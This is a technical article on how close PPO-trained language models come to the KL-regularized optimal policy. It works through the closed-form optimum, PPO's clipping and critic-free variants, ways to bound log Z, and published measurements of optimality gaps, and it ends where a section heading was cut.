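# How close PPO-trained language models come to the KL-regularized optimum, and what stops them

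## The target of KL-regularized training and how PPO pursues it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's preferences after it has learned to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect human judgments about which of several answers is best, and fit a second model to those judgments. Finally, the first model generates answers, the second model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The classic algorithm for this step is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and several newer ones are variations on it.

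Researchers often describe the result of KL-regularized training with the formula for its optimal policy. A real run makes a finite number of small updates and may end at a different policy. To compare the two, this section gives the formula first and then describes the training procedure.

A prompt x is the text the model receives, and a response y is the text it produces, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the whole response, π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over responses is called the policy. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x, y), that estimates how much people would like the response. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model that reinforcement learning starts from, usually one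 that developers have already trained on example answers. It stays frozen while training changes a copy of it, π.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence expresses how far the copy has moved:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

KL(π‖π_ref) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. For example, if π always gives the same response, and π_ref gives that response with probability 0.01, then KL(π‖π_ref) is log 100, about 4.6 nats, whereas KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite because π_ref produces responses that π never does.

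### The objective and its maximum

Maximizing reward alone has a degenerate solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimal policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Reward models are also imperfect, and they are least reliable on text unlike their training data. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the reward in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to a language model (GPT-2). They used it to encourage variety, to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and, in their story-continuation tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic.

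The resulting objective, for a single prompt, is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π. Training averages J over many prompts. The penalty coefficient β works as an exchange rate, the amount of expected reward that one extra nat of divergence must bring in to be worthwhile. Its size means something only relative to the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have variance 1 on the starting model's outputs, and then used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and β = 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

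The maximum of J has a closed form, and a few lines of algebra suffice to find it. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. Writing out both terms as sums over responses gives

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y))]

and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This is nearly a KL divergence. The one obstacle is that the quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z, the partition function, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

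Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting π* into the previous line leaves a constant behind:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π*, the KL-regularized optimum, is the unique maximizer of J, and the maximum is β log Z. Ziegler and colleagues give the same form for the optimal policy. Korbak and colleagues show that maximizing J is equivalent to minimizing the divergence from π*, and they interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the full identity as a lemma that holds for every distribution π.

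The identity is useful here because it holds for any policy, even a half-trained or badly trained one. The policy's shortfall from the maximum, or optimality gap, is exactly β KL(π‖π*). This divergence compares π with the optimum π* rather than with the policy that training started from, which is the comparison the penalty uses.

Computing π* directly is infeasible because Z is a sum over every possible continuation. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, stories continued for 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10^113 different continuations. There may also be no setting of the network's weights that reproduces π* exactly, as Korbak and colleagues note, so even unlimited training might leave a small gap. Training therefore draws samples and adjusts the weights to try to get close to π*.

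### A case with three responses

As a toy example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. Suppose also that the reference policy strongly favours the worst of them and that β = 0.5.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(r/β) | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.426 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.315 |
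| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.546 | 0.259 |

The fourth column adds up to Z ≈ 2.111, and dividing each of its entries by Z gives the last column. Before training, the expected reward is 0.110 and the penalty is zero, so J = 0.110. At the optimum, the expected reward is 0.832 and the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.917 nats, so J = 0.832 − 0.5 × 0.917 ≈ 0.374, which agrees with β log Z.

Response A earns no reward but is still the most common response at the optimum, because the reference policy gives it high probability and the KL penalty at β = 0.5 discourages large departures from that policy. A policy that always answered C would score 2 − 0.5 × 4.605 ≈ −0.30, which is worse than the untrained model. The optimum depends strongly on β. With β = 1 it is about (0.739, 0.201, 0.061), fairly close to the reference policy, and with β = 0.25 it is about (0.025, 0.138, 0.837).

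A policy partway through training might be (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). Its objective is 0.293, so it has achieved about 69 per cent of the available improvement, but it is only 0.214 nats from the reference policy, less than a quarter of the optimum's 0.917. A run can therefore look nearly finished by its objective value while its policy is still much closer to the reference policy than the optimum is.

### One iteration of PPO

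*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO trains a language model by repeating a short cycle.

The cycle begins with the current policy sampling responses to a batch of prompts (Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 512 or 1,024). The software records the probability the policy assigned to each token as it sampled it. For the rest of the iteration, the policy that wrote the batch is called the old policy, π_old. The model can learn directly only from responses that appear in a batch. In the toy case, the untrained policy produces C about once in a hundred samples.

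Next, the reward model gives each complete response a single score. PPO credits that score to the final token, which marks the end of the text (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024, *Back to Basics*).

Training applies the penalty by subtracting β log [π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t)] from the reward at each token t, where both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, these deductions add up to β times the log-ratio for the whole response. The expected total over responses sampled from π is exactly β KL(π‖π_ref). If a token is less likely under π than under π_ref, its deduction is negative and raises the reward. The usual implementation computes the deductions once per batch, using the old policy's probabilities, and keeps them fixed during the gradient steps that follow.

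The algorithm then has to decide which tokens deserve to become more likely. A high reward is not enough, since every response to an easy prompt may score well. PPO uses the advantage, the amount by which an outcome beats expectation, and it takes the expectation from a second network, the value function or critic V, which predicts the reward still to come, net of penalties, from each point in the response. With R_t for the reward at token t after the deduction, the one-step surprise is

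δ_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where s_t stands for the prompt and the text so far. The advantage estimate is a weighted sum of this surprise and the later ones, A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …, and Lambert gives λ = 0.95 as a common default for language models. A smaller λ leans more on the critic's predictions, which lowers the noise and lets in the critic's errors.

The toy case, with each response treated as a single token and a perfect critic, shows how the penalty acts through these advantages. At the start no deduction applies, the average reward is 0.11, and the advantages of A, B and C are −0.11, 0.89 and 1.89. At the halfway policy (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the rewards after deduction are 0.126, 0.601 and 0.849, and the advantages have shrunk to −0.17, 0.31 and 0.56. At π* all three rewards after deduction equal 0.374, which is β log Z, and every advantage is zero. The KL penalty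 therefore weakens the learning signal as the policy nears π* and pushes the policy back if it overshoots, rather than setting a hard limit on its distance from the reference policy.

With the advantages in hand, the algorithm takes gradient steps on the policy's weights. Generating text is expensive, so PPO typically uses each batch more than once, and one pass over the batch is an inner epoch. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, and PPO keeps track of the difference through a ratio for each token:

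ρ_t = π(y_t) / π_old(y_t)

It then maximizes the average over tokens of

min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε by the nearest edge of the band. Schulman and colleagues suggested a clip range of ε = 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the expression rises with ρ_t until the ratio reaches 1.2 and is flat from there on, so the gradient from that token vanishes. For a token with a negative advantage, it becomes flat once the ratio has fallen below 0.8. Everywhere else the gradient is the ordinary one. That includes tokens whose ratio has gone the wrong way: if a good token has become less likely, even far less likely, PPO still pushes it back up. (The critic gets gradient steps of its own at the same time, toward better predictions.)

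PPO uses a clip because it can take several gradient steps on the same batch of data. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty. At the first gradient step on a batch, π and π_old are identical and every ratio is 1, so a run that takes only one step per batch never activates the clip. Lambert says one to four steps per batch is common, and Ziegler and colleagues took four.

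Finally the updated policy becomes the new old policy, the algorithm discards the batch, and the cycle begins again.

### Two anchors

The reference policy and the old policy both limit how far π moves in this loop, and they are easy to confuse. Ahmadian and colleagues note in their definition of the clipped loss that the old policy is "not the same as" the reference policy, and Lambert attaches a similar warning to example code. The reference policy is a complete frozen model, held in memory with the policy, the critic and the reward model. The old policy need not exist as a separate model during the gradient steps, since its recorded token probabilities are enough.

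The notation in the original PPO paper adds to the confusion, because Schulman and colleagues also tried a version with a KL penalty and wrote its coefficient as β. Their penalty, KL(π_old‖π), was meant to limit the size of one update. It is anchored to the old policy and takes the two distributions in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty, which applies to the total distance the policy has moved since the start of training.

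The toy case shows how much this matters. Suppose an algorithm maximizes expected reward minus 0.5 times the divergence from the old policy, and solves that problem exactly in every iteration. The algebra is the same as before with π_old in place of π_ref; Zhang's lemma uses the policy that generated the data as its anchor. The first iteration lands on (0.426, 0.315, 0.259), the π* in the table. With a fixed reference policy, the algorithm would stay there. Here the anchor moves to that point too, so the second iteration lands on (0.025, 0.138, 0.837), which would be the optimum for a fixed anchor only at β = 0.25. After a few more iterations, nearly all the probability is on C.

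The reference point for PPO's clip also moves during training, although the clip is not a KL penalty. If C has probability 0.01 under the old policy, its samples stop pushing that probability up once it passes 0.012. In the next iteration, the threshold is 1.2 times the new probability. The clip limits the incentive to change the policy within a batch, but it doesn't track how far the policy has moved since the start of the run.

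The target π* depends on β and the reference policy, so it shifts if either changes during training. To make runs comparable, Ziegler and colleagues in some experiments adjusted β continually to hold the policy at a chosen distance from the reference, 6 nats for one task and 10 for another. Most current implementations keep β constant, according to Lambert. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace the reference policy from time to time so that the model can move away from its first checkpoint.

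### Variants without a critic

Much recent training drops the critic. The best-known method that does so is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of PPO that needs less memory. It samples a group of responses to each prompt. In the version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in the response gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio between the current and old policies.

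GRPO also keeps the KL penalty, but adds it to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, so the penalty's gradient changes at every inner step. Zhang and colleagues found that the penalty lacks the weight needed to correct for sampling from the old policy. Once π has moved away from π_old, the gradient is in general no longer that of the intended objective. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the tradeoff between reward and divergence from prompt to prompt. In the toy case, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.34 under the reference policy, so a nominal β of 0.5 initially acts like one of about 0.17. The formula for π* therefore describes GRPO's target less exactly than PPO's.

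Ahmadian and colleagues favour simpler methods than PPO. REINFORCE, an older algorithm, treats the whole response as one action and weights its gradient by the reward minus a running average of rewards. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) instead subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Both methods keep the penalty for divergence from the reference policy but do not use PPO's clipping.

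Some recent systems do the reverse, keeping the clip and omitting the KL penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) both do this when training models to use tools on mathematical problems, and *AgentMath* does so explicitly to encourage exploration. With β at zero, the objective is reward alone, and its maximum is the collapsed policy that Korbak and colleagues described. The only remaining reference point is the old policy, which changes as the model trains.

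π* depends only on the reference policy, the reward and β. The result of a PPO run can also depend on the clip range, the number of inner epochs, the learning rate, the batch size, the quality of the advantage estimates and when the run is stopped. If the optimizer always ran to convergence, most of these would affect only training time and compute. Because real runs are finite, any of them could leave the policy short of π* or, when there is no KL penalty, keep it from collapsing.

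## Measuring how far a trained policy is from the optimum

We can use the identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*) to grade a training run by its optimality gap, which is the maximum of the objective minus the value the policy reached. The policy's value is easy to get, since training software usually logs both the average reward and the average log-ratio. The maximum, β log Z, is hard to compute because Z has a term for every response the reference policy could produce. Few papers report the gap because few attempt that sum.

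Without log Z, a training curve shows how much a policy has improved but not how far it remains from the optimum. As long as the reward, the reference policy and β stay fixed, log Z is the same for every policy, so the increase in J between two checkpoints equals β times the decrease in divergence from π*. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves this identity for an average over prompts, which is the form a training log would use. With β = 0.05, a rise of 0.1 in J means that the divergence has fallen by 2 nats, but the remaining divergence could be 1 nat or 100. A plateau in J doesn't show that the policy is near the optimum either, because learning can stall far from it.

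Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, so one can estimate it by drawing a few hundred responses, scoring them and taking the mean of exp(r/β). This estimate is often bad because it depends heavily on rare, high-scoring responses. In the toy case with β = 0.25, response C supplies 84 per cent of Z, although the reference policy produces it only 1 per cent of the time. About 37 per cent of batches of 100 contain no C, and the estimate from those batches is near 6, while the true value is 35.6. Underestimating log Z makes the policy look closer to the optimum than it is.

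### Bounding log Z from both sides

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, enclose log Z between a lower and an upper bound. They start from importance sampling. Take any distribution q that one can sample from and whose probabilities one can compute, such as the trained policy itself, and give each response the weight

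w(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / q(y)

The average of w over samples from q is exactly Z. (In their notation β is the inverse of the penalty coefficient.) The average of log w is more useful, because its error has a known sign:

E_q[log w] = log Z − KL(q‖π*)

E_π*[log w] = log Z + KL(π*‖q)

Samples from q therefore give a lower bound on log Z, and samples from π* give an upper bound. In the toy case with β = 0.5, log Z is 0.747. The bounds are 0.22 and 1.66 when q is the reference policy. They tighten to 0.59 and 0.92 when q is the half-trained policy (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), because that policy is closer to π*.

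Averaging the weights of K responses before taking the logarithm tightens both bounds. All K responses come from q for the lower bound, while the upper bound uses one exact sample from π* and K − 1 samples from q. Both bounds converge to log Z as K grows, whatever the choice of q, but a poor q can require an enormous K.

Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the computation wasted on complete responses that turn out to have negligible weight. It extends K partial responses in parallel, one token at a time, copying promising ones and dropping others along the way. Zhao and colleagues identify the promising ones by training "twist functions", which estimate the expected exponentiated reward of the completed response given the partial text. These functions play much the same role as PPO's critic. If they are inaccurate, the bounds are looser but still valid.

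One test targeted stories that a classifier rated more than 99 per cent likely to be toxic. Finding one by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of tries. Importance sampling from the untrained model generally found none, so its lower bound was far too low. Resampling with the twist functions eventually brought the upper and lower bounds together, and building the twist functions into q achieved this with orders of magnitude fewer samples.

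Once log Z is known, KL(π‖π*) can be estimated from samples of the trained policy. With samples from π*, we can also estimate KL(π*‖π), which is large when the policy has dropped responses that π* would often produce. PPO's objective penalizes such omissions only weakly, so KL(π*‖π) is a useful additional check.

The main obstacle to wider use is getting an exact sample from π*. If exp(r/β) has a known ceiling, rejection sampling can produce one by drawing responses from the reference policy and accepting each with probability proportional to exp(r/β). This works as long as acceptances are reasonably common. When Zhao and colleagues sharpened their toxicity target to the equivalent of β = 0.1, they had no exact samples and therefore no upper bound.

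### PPO on three small tasks

Zhao and colleagues applied these tools to PPO and five other methods. In each task the reward is a log probability and β is 1, so π* is the reference model's distribution conditioned on some event.

For toxic stories, TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model, continued "Once upon a time, there was a" for 20 tokens, and the event was a classifier judging the text toxic. For reviews, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this" for 10 tokens, and the event was a one-star rating. In the harder infilling task, TinyStories had to write 15 tokens that led into a given ten-token continuation, and the evaluation averaged over 2,000 different continuations. Exact samples are easy to get in that task because when the model writes all 25 tokens itself, the first 15 are an exact sample conditioned on the last ten.

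The table gives KL(π‖π*) and then KL(π*‖π), in nats. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) trains a policy on exact or approximate samples from the target. The last four methods learn twist functions in different ways and use them to adjust the reference model's next-token probabilities.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |
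| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |

PPO minimizes KL(π‖π*), and on toxic stories it reaches the lowest value of the six methods, 0.98 nats over 20 tokens, or about 0.05 nats per token. On reviews it has the highest average KL, but its five training runs varied a lot (the 95 per cent interval is ±0.31), and all six methods finished within about a nat of the target. On infilling, PPO's KL is 19.37 nats, so a typical response from its policy is more than a hundred million times more likely under that policy than under π*.

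PPO's infilling result is bad in absolute terms but second-best in its column. Even DPG, which had exact target samples to learn from, ended 13 nats away, so the task itself accounts for much of the difficulty. Length contributes to that difficulty, since PPO's figure fell to 0.52 and DPG's to 0.16 when Zhao and colleagues cut the task to two generated tokens and one given token. Even in that easy version, PPO's KL(π*‖π) was 1.09, against 0.14 for DPG, so PPO was missing responses that the target favours.

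These conditions favor PPO. On the two easy tasks, PPO trained on about 205,000 responses to a single prompt (2,048 batches of 100). Zhao and colleagues searched over learning rates but did not tune the number of gradient steps per batch, which was four. A production run spreads its responses over thousands of prompts, generates hundreds of tokens per response, and usually has a smaller β. The results show that PPO can get within about a nat of π* when responses are short and samples are plentiful. The tables omit the untrained model's distance from π*, so we can't tell what fraction of that distance PPO closed.

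Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trained DistilGPT2 on the prompt "This man is a" with at most two output tokens. With outputs this short, they could compute exactly the total probability of outputs containing words from a list of mostly swear words. PPO reduced that probability quickly at first and then barely at all. A method that deliberately sought out bad outputs reduced it much further, with nearly identical average reward. Policies with similar average reward can therefore still differ in how likely they are to produce rare responses.

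### Larger models and simpler rewards

Measurements on larger models are scarce. In the closest one, *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose the next step in a plan. In one task the model picked the next safety test from seven options, and in the other it moved to one of two neighbouring checkpoints in a physics problem. They count all texts that lead to the same choice as one response, which makes Z tractable because it has at most seven terms. With so few choices, 4,096 samples from each starting point are enough to estimate the choice probabilities before and after training.

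Training ran for eight rounds of PPO, with a new reference policy after each. If every round reached its optimum exactly, the changes would compound as in the moving-anchor example above, and round m would end at the optimum relative to the original model with a KL coefficient of 0.375/m. Song and Zhu compared pairs of rounds to find the coefficient that the model's outputs actually matched. For two optima with the same reference policy, log Z cancels when the KL divergences in both directions are added, and the sum equals the difference in average reward times the difference in 1/β.

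The fitted effective β was 3.04 times the nominal value in the safety task and 3.45 times in the physics task. After eight rounds the nominal coefficient was 0.047, but the choices resembled the optimum for a coefficient of about 0.14 in the safety task and 0.16 in the physics task. Training had shifted the log-odds between options by roughly a third of what the formula requires. Song and Zhu attribute this to the finite number of updates, which is plausible, but the fit alone cannot rule out other causes of weaker learning, such as the limited capacity of the small adapter they trained instead of the full network.

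With β rescaled this way, the formula's predicted changes in the choice probabilities correlate with the measured changes at 0.76 and 0.89. The policy therefore moved broadly toward π* but stopped before reaching it. A correlation of 0.76 leaves over 40 per cent of the variance unexplained. Choosing among seven options is also a far smaller problem than writing an essay.

Tasks with right-or-wrong answers offer another way to make Z tractable. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates the maximum of the objective by sampling from the reference policy and averaging exp(r/β). If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy succeeds with probability p, the average has a simple form:

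Z = 1 − p + p exp(1/β)

Suppose the starting model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time and β = 0.05. The maximum of J is then 0.94. A trained model that solves the problem 60 per cent of the time, at a divergence of 0.5 nats from the starting model, has J = 0.575, so its divergence from π*, KL(π‖π*), is 7.3 nats. The same divergence for the starting model is 12.8 nats, but the divergence of π* from the starting model is only 1.2 nats. The two directions differ so much because π* almost never fails, so any failure by π counts heavily in KL(π‖π*).

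The calculation requires the starting model's success rate, the trained model's success rate and its divergence from the reference policy, separately for each prompt. Teams that train on mathematics or code could easily collect all three, except on problems that the starting model almost never solves.

Estimates from the current policy's own responses need more care. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) approximates log Z during training by reweighting a group of such responses, then splits the estimate into the group's mean reward and its mean log-ratio. With β = 1, the mean reward minus the mean log-ratio is an estimate of the policy's own J, which equals log Z only if the policy has reached π*. This estimate may work well as a training baseline, but using it in place of log Z to measure the optimality gap would give zero for every policy.

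### An order-of-magnitude check

A rough calculation can indicate whether the penalty alone could explain why a policy stayed close to its starting point. Suppose that rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) moves its mean up by σ²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. The divergence of the optimum from the reference policy is then

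KL(π*‖π_ref) = σ² / (2β²)

With σ = 1 and β = 0.02, the optimum is 1,250 nats from the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to σ = 1 and used β values of 0.1 and 0.03, for which the formula gives 50 and about 556 nats.

These figures are not credible as distances. An optimum at 1,250 nats has an average reward 50 standard deviations above the reference policy's, and no reward model has a normal distribution that far out. Any reward with a maximum also puts a ceiling on the divergence. Let p_best be the total probability that the reference policy gives to the top-scoring responses. A policy that produces only those, in their original proportions, has J = r_max + β log p_best. The optimum does at least as well, and its average reward is at most r_max, so

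KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ −log p_best

For a problem that the reference policy solves once in a thousand tries, the KL ceiling is 6.9 nats, however small β is. If the best summary is 50 tokens long and has a surprisal of about 1 nat per token under the reference policy, the ceiling is about 50 nats. It can reach several hundred nats if the reference policy would almost never write the response that the reward model scores highest.

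The check is therefore most informative when it uses the distance the policy moved. Under the same normal assumption, a policy d nats from the reference can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2d). At 10 nats this is about 4.5 standard deviations, a long but not absurd extrapolation. If the gain is smaller, part of the divergence came from changes that did not improve the reward. For a policy on the optimal curve, one more nat at that distance would raise the reward by σ/√(2d), or 0.22 for σ = 1, about eleven times the added penalty at β = 0.02. If the reward is still rising at that rate, the penalty did not stop the run, and the cause is the optimizer, the update budget or the decision to stop. If the reward has levelled off because the model already gives top-scoring answers, π* would also have a small divergence.

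### Tests that avoid log Z

A more direct test compares rewards with log-ratios. At the optimum, r(y) − β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] equals the same number, β log Z, for every response to a given prompt that the reference policy can produce. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) derive this condition in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* and build their analysis on it. On a plot of log-ratio against reward, the responses to one prompt should therefore lie on a straight line with slope 1/β.

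For the half-trained toy policy, the log-ratios of A, B and C are −0.25, 0.80 and 2.30. The slope is 1.05 between A and B and 1.50 between B and C, while for π* it would be 2 throughout. If the line is straight but too shallow, the policy looks like the optimum for a larger β. Scatter around the line means that probabilities have changed for reasons unrelated to the reward. The plot has to treat each prompt separately because each has its own Z, and it covers only sampled and scored responses.

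A coarser test plots average reward against divergence from the reference policy for runs with different β. The optimal policies for different β form a frontier, because no policy can earn more reward than an optimal one at the same divergence. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO in this way with its own method, KLQ, which trains the policy through estimates of each token's value instead of a clipped ratio. The experiments used Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on Reddit summaries and single-turn dialogue, with 75,000 sampled responses per run. The two algorithms reached very similar combinations of reward and divergence.

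That agreement could mean that both reached the frontier, or that the same update budget stopped both short of it. The frontier's location is unknown here, and the curves were noisy enough that a larger divergence did not always bring a higher reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the best, needs less KL than reinforcement learning for a similar reward, so at least some trained policies lie below the frontier. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred KLQ's responses at every β, though on only 32 prompts per dataset, so two policies with the same reward and divergence can evidently still write differently.

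For models trained on right-or-wrong answers, the best-known indirect measure is the sampling-efficiency gap. This is the share of problems that the starting model solves at least once in 256 tries, minus the share that the trained model solves in a single try. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The gap stayed above 40 percentage points for all the algorithms they compared, including PPO and GRPO.

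The implications for π* depend on β. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 256 tries, the optimum solves it 99 per cent of the time for β = 0.1 but only 3 per cent of the time for β = 0.5. So with a small penalty or none, a policy at the optimum would have almost no gap on such problems, and a gap of 40 points is strong evidence of a shortfall. With a large penalty, much of the gap would remain even at the optimum. The measure also mixes optimization with generalization whenever the test problems were not among the training prompts.

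The 256-try score may also be too high a ceiling. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a model with many tries can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they required both correct reasoning and a correct answer, trained models still outperformed their starting models, even with many tries. This weakens the claim that the starting model could already solve those problems. It matters less for the distance to π*, because a reward that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess full credit, and so does the optimum for that reward.

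### Gaps that more training would not close

A gap may remain even after long training because the network cannot represent π*. In their 2024 experiments, Zhao and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a new linear output layer. The linear layer reached worse KL divergences than a three-layer network on top of the same frozen model, and they concluded that it lacked capacity. More training cannot bring such a gap to zero. Full fine-tuning of a large model is much less constrained, but the same weights still have to determine the policy for every prompt.

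Another possibility is that the code optimizes a different objective from the one in the formula. Software has to estimate the KL penalty from samples, and two estimators are common. The first, k1, is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref). The second, k3, is π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref), which is never negative and often less noisy. Both have the right average. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, show that a correct average does not guarantee a correct gradient:

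- Subtracting k1 from the reward, as PPO does, gives the correct gradient of KL(π‖π_ref).
- Adding k1 to the loss and differentiating it gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty contributes only noise.
- Adding k3 to the loss, as GRPO does, replaces the correct coefficient log(π/π_ref) with 1 − π_ref/π. The two nearly agree while π is close to π_ref. For a response that has become much more likely, the correct coefficient keeps growing, whereas GRPO's never exceeds 1.

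For single-token responses sampled from the current policy, the average gradient of k3 in the loss is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the opposite order. The policy that maximizes the objective is then π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the toy case with β = 0.5, this is about (0.22, 0.04, 0.73), whereas π* is (0.43, 0.32, 0.26). The policy moves too far toward C because the penalty does little to limit C once C is common. Its value of J is about 0.11, no better than the untrained model's. A run that converged perfectly on this objective would therefore have a large optimality gap relative to π*, even though it would be further from the reference policy than π* is.

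*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mathematical reasoning task, using either the k1 or the k3 estimator of the KL divergence and placing it in either the reward or the loss. Only k1 in the reward has an unbiased gradient, and it gave better results on both the training task and other tasks. Training became unstable with k1 in the loss and collapsed with k3 in the reward. It remained stable with k3 in the loss despite the biased gradient, so stability doesn't show that training is maximizing the intended objective.

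Old data can cause a third kind of permanent gap. PPO's later gradient steps on a batch use responses from a policy that has since changed, and systems that generate text and train in parallel may use much older responses. Cao and colleagues ask when π* is a stationary point of such an update, meaning that a policy already at π* would stay there on average. They consider updates that weight whole responses and subtract one baseline per prompt. They prove that when the reward includes a KL penalty, π* can be stationary only if the weights correct for the full probability ratio of each response or the baseline at π* equals β log Z. The full ratio is a product over all tokens, and its variance typically grows exponentially with length, so they favour the baseline condition. The average penalized reward of each prompt's group of responses meets this condition at π*.

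To see why the baseline matters, suppose the toy policy is exactly at π* but is trained on samples from the reference policy. Every response then has a penalized reward of 0.374, so a baseline of 0.374 leaves the policy unchanged. If the baseline is 0.1 too low, every response has an advantage of 0.1. With fresh samples from π*, the resulting updates would cancel on average. But A makes up 90 per cent of the reference policy's samples, compared with 43 per cent under π*, so the update makes A more likely and moves the policy away from the optimum.

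Ordinary PPO is less exposed to this problem because it draws a new batch each iteration, and its first gradient step uses samples from the current policy. The risk grows as the data gets older. *A Comedy of Estimators* points out that none of its four combinations gives an unbiased gradient for whole responses on off-policy data, although the penalty still helped stabilize asynchronous training.

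## What PPO's clipping limits and what it leaves free

PPO's clip can slow the growth of rare tokens' probabilities because it restricts how much each token's probability can change in one iteration. This could leave a trained policy short of π*, but the clip is far too loose to explain why a policy stays near its reference policy.

### When the gradient vanishes

Without clipping, each token contributes a gradient proportional to its ratio ρ times its advantage. With ε = 0.2, the clip removes that gradient only when the advantage is positive and ρ is above 1.2, or when the advantage is negative and ρ is below 0.8.

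| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Pushes the probability up | Pushes the probability up | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Pushes the probability down | Pushes the probability down |

The minimum in PPO's formula preserves the gradient for tokens whose probability has moved the wrong way. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping the ratio without taking the minimum. Those tokens then lost their gradient too, and the method performed extremely badly.

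### Why ratios leave the band

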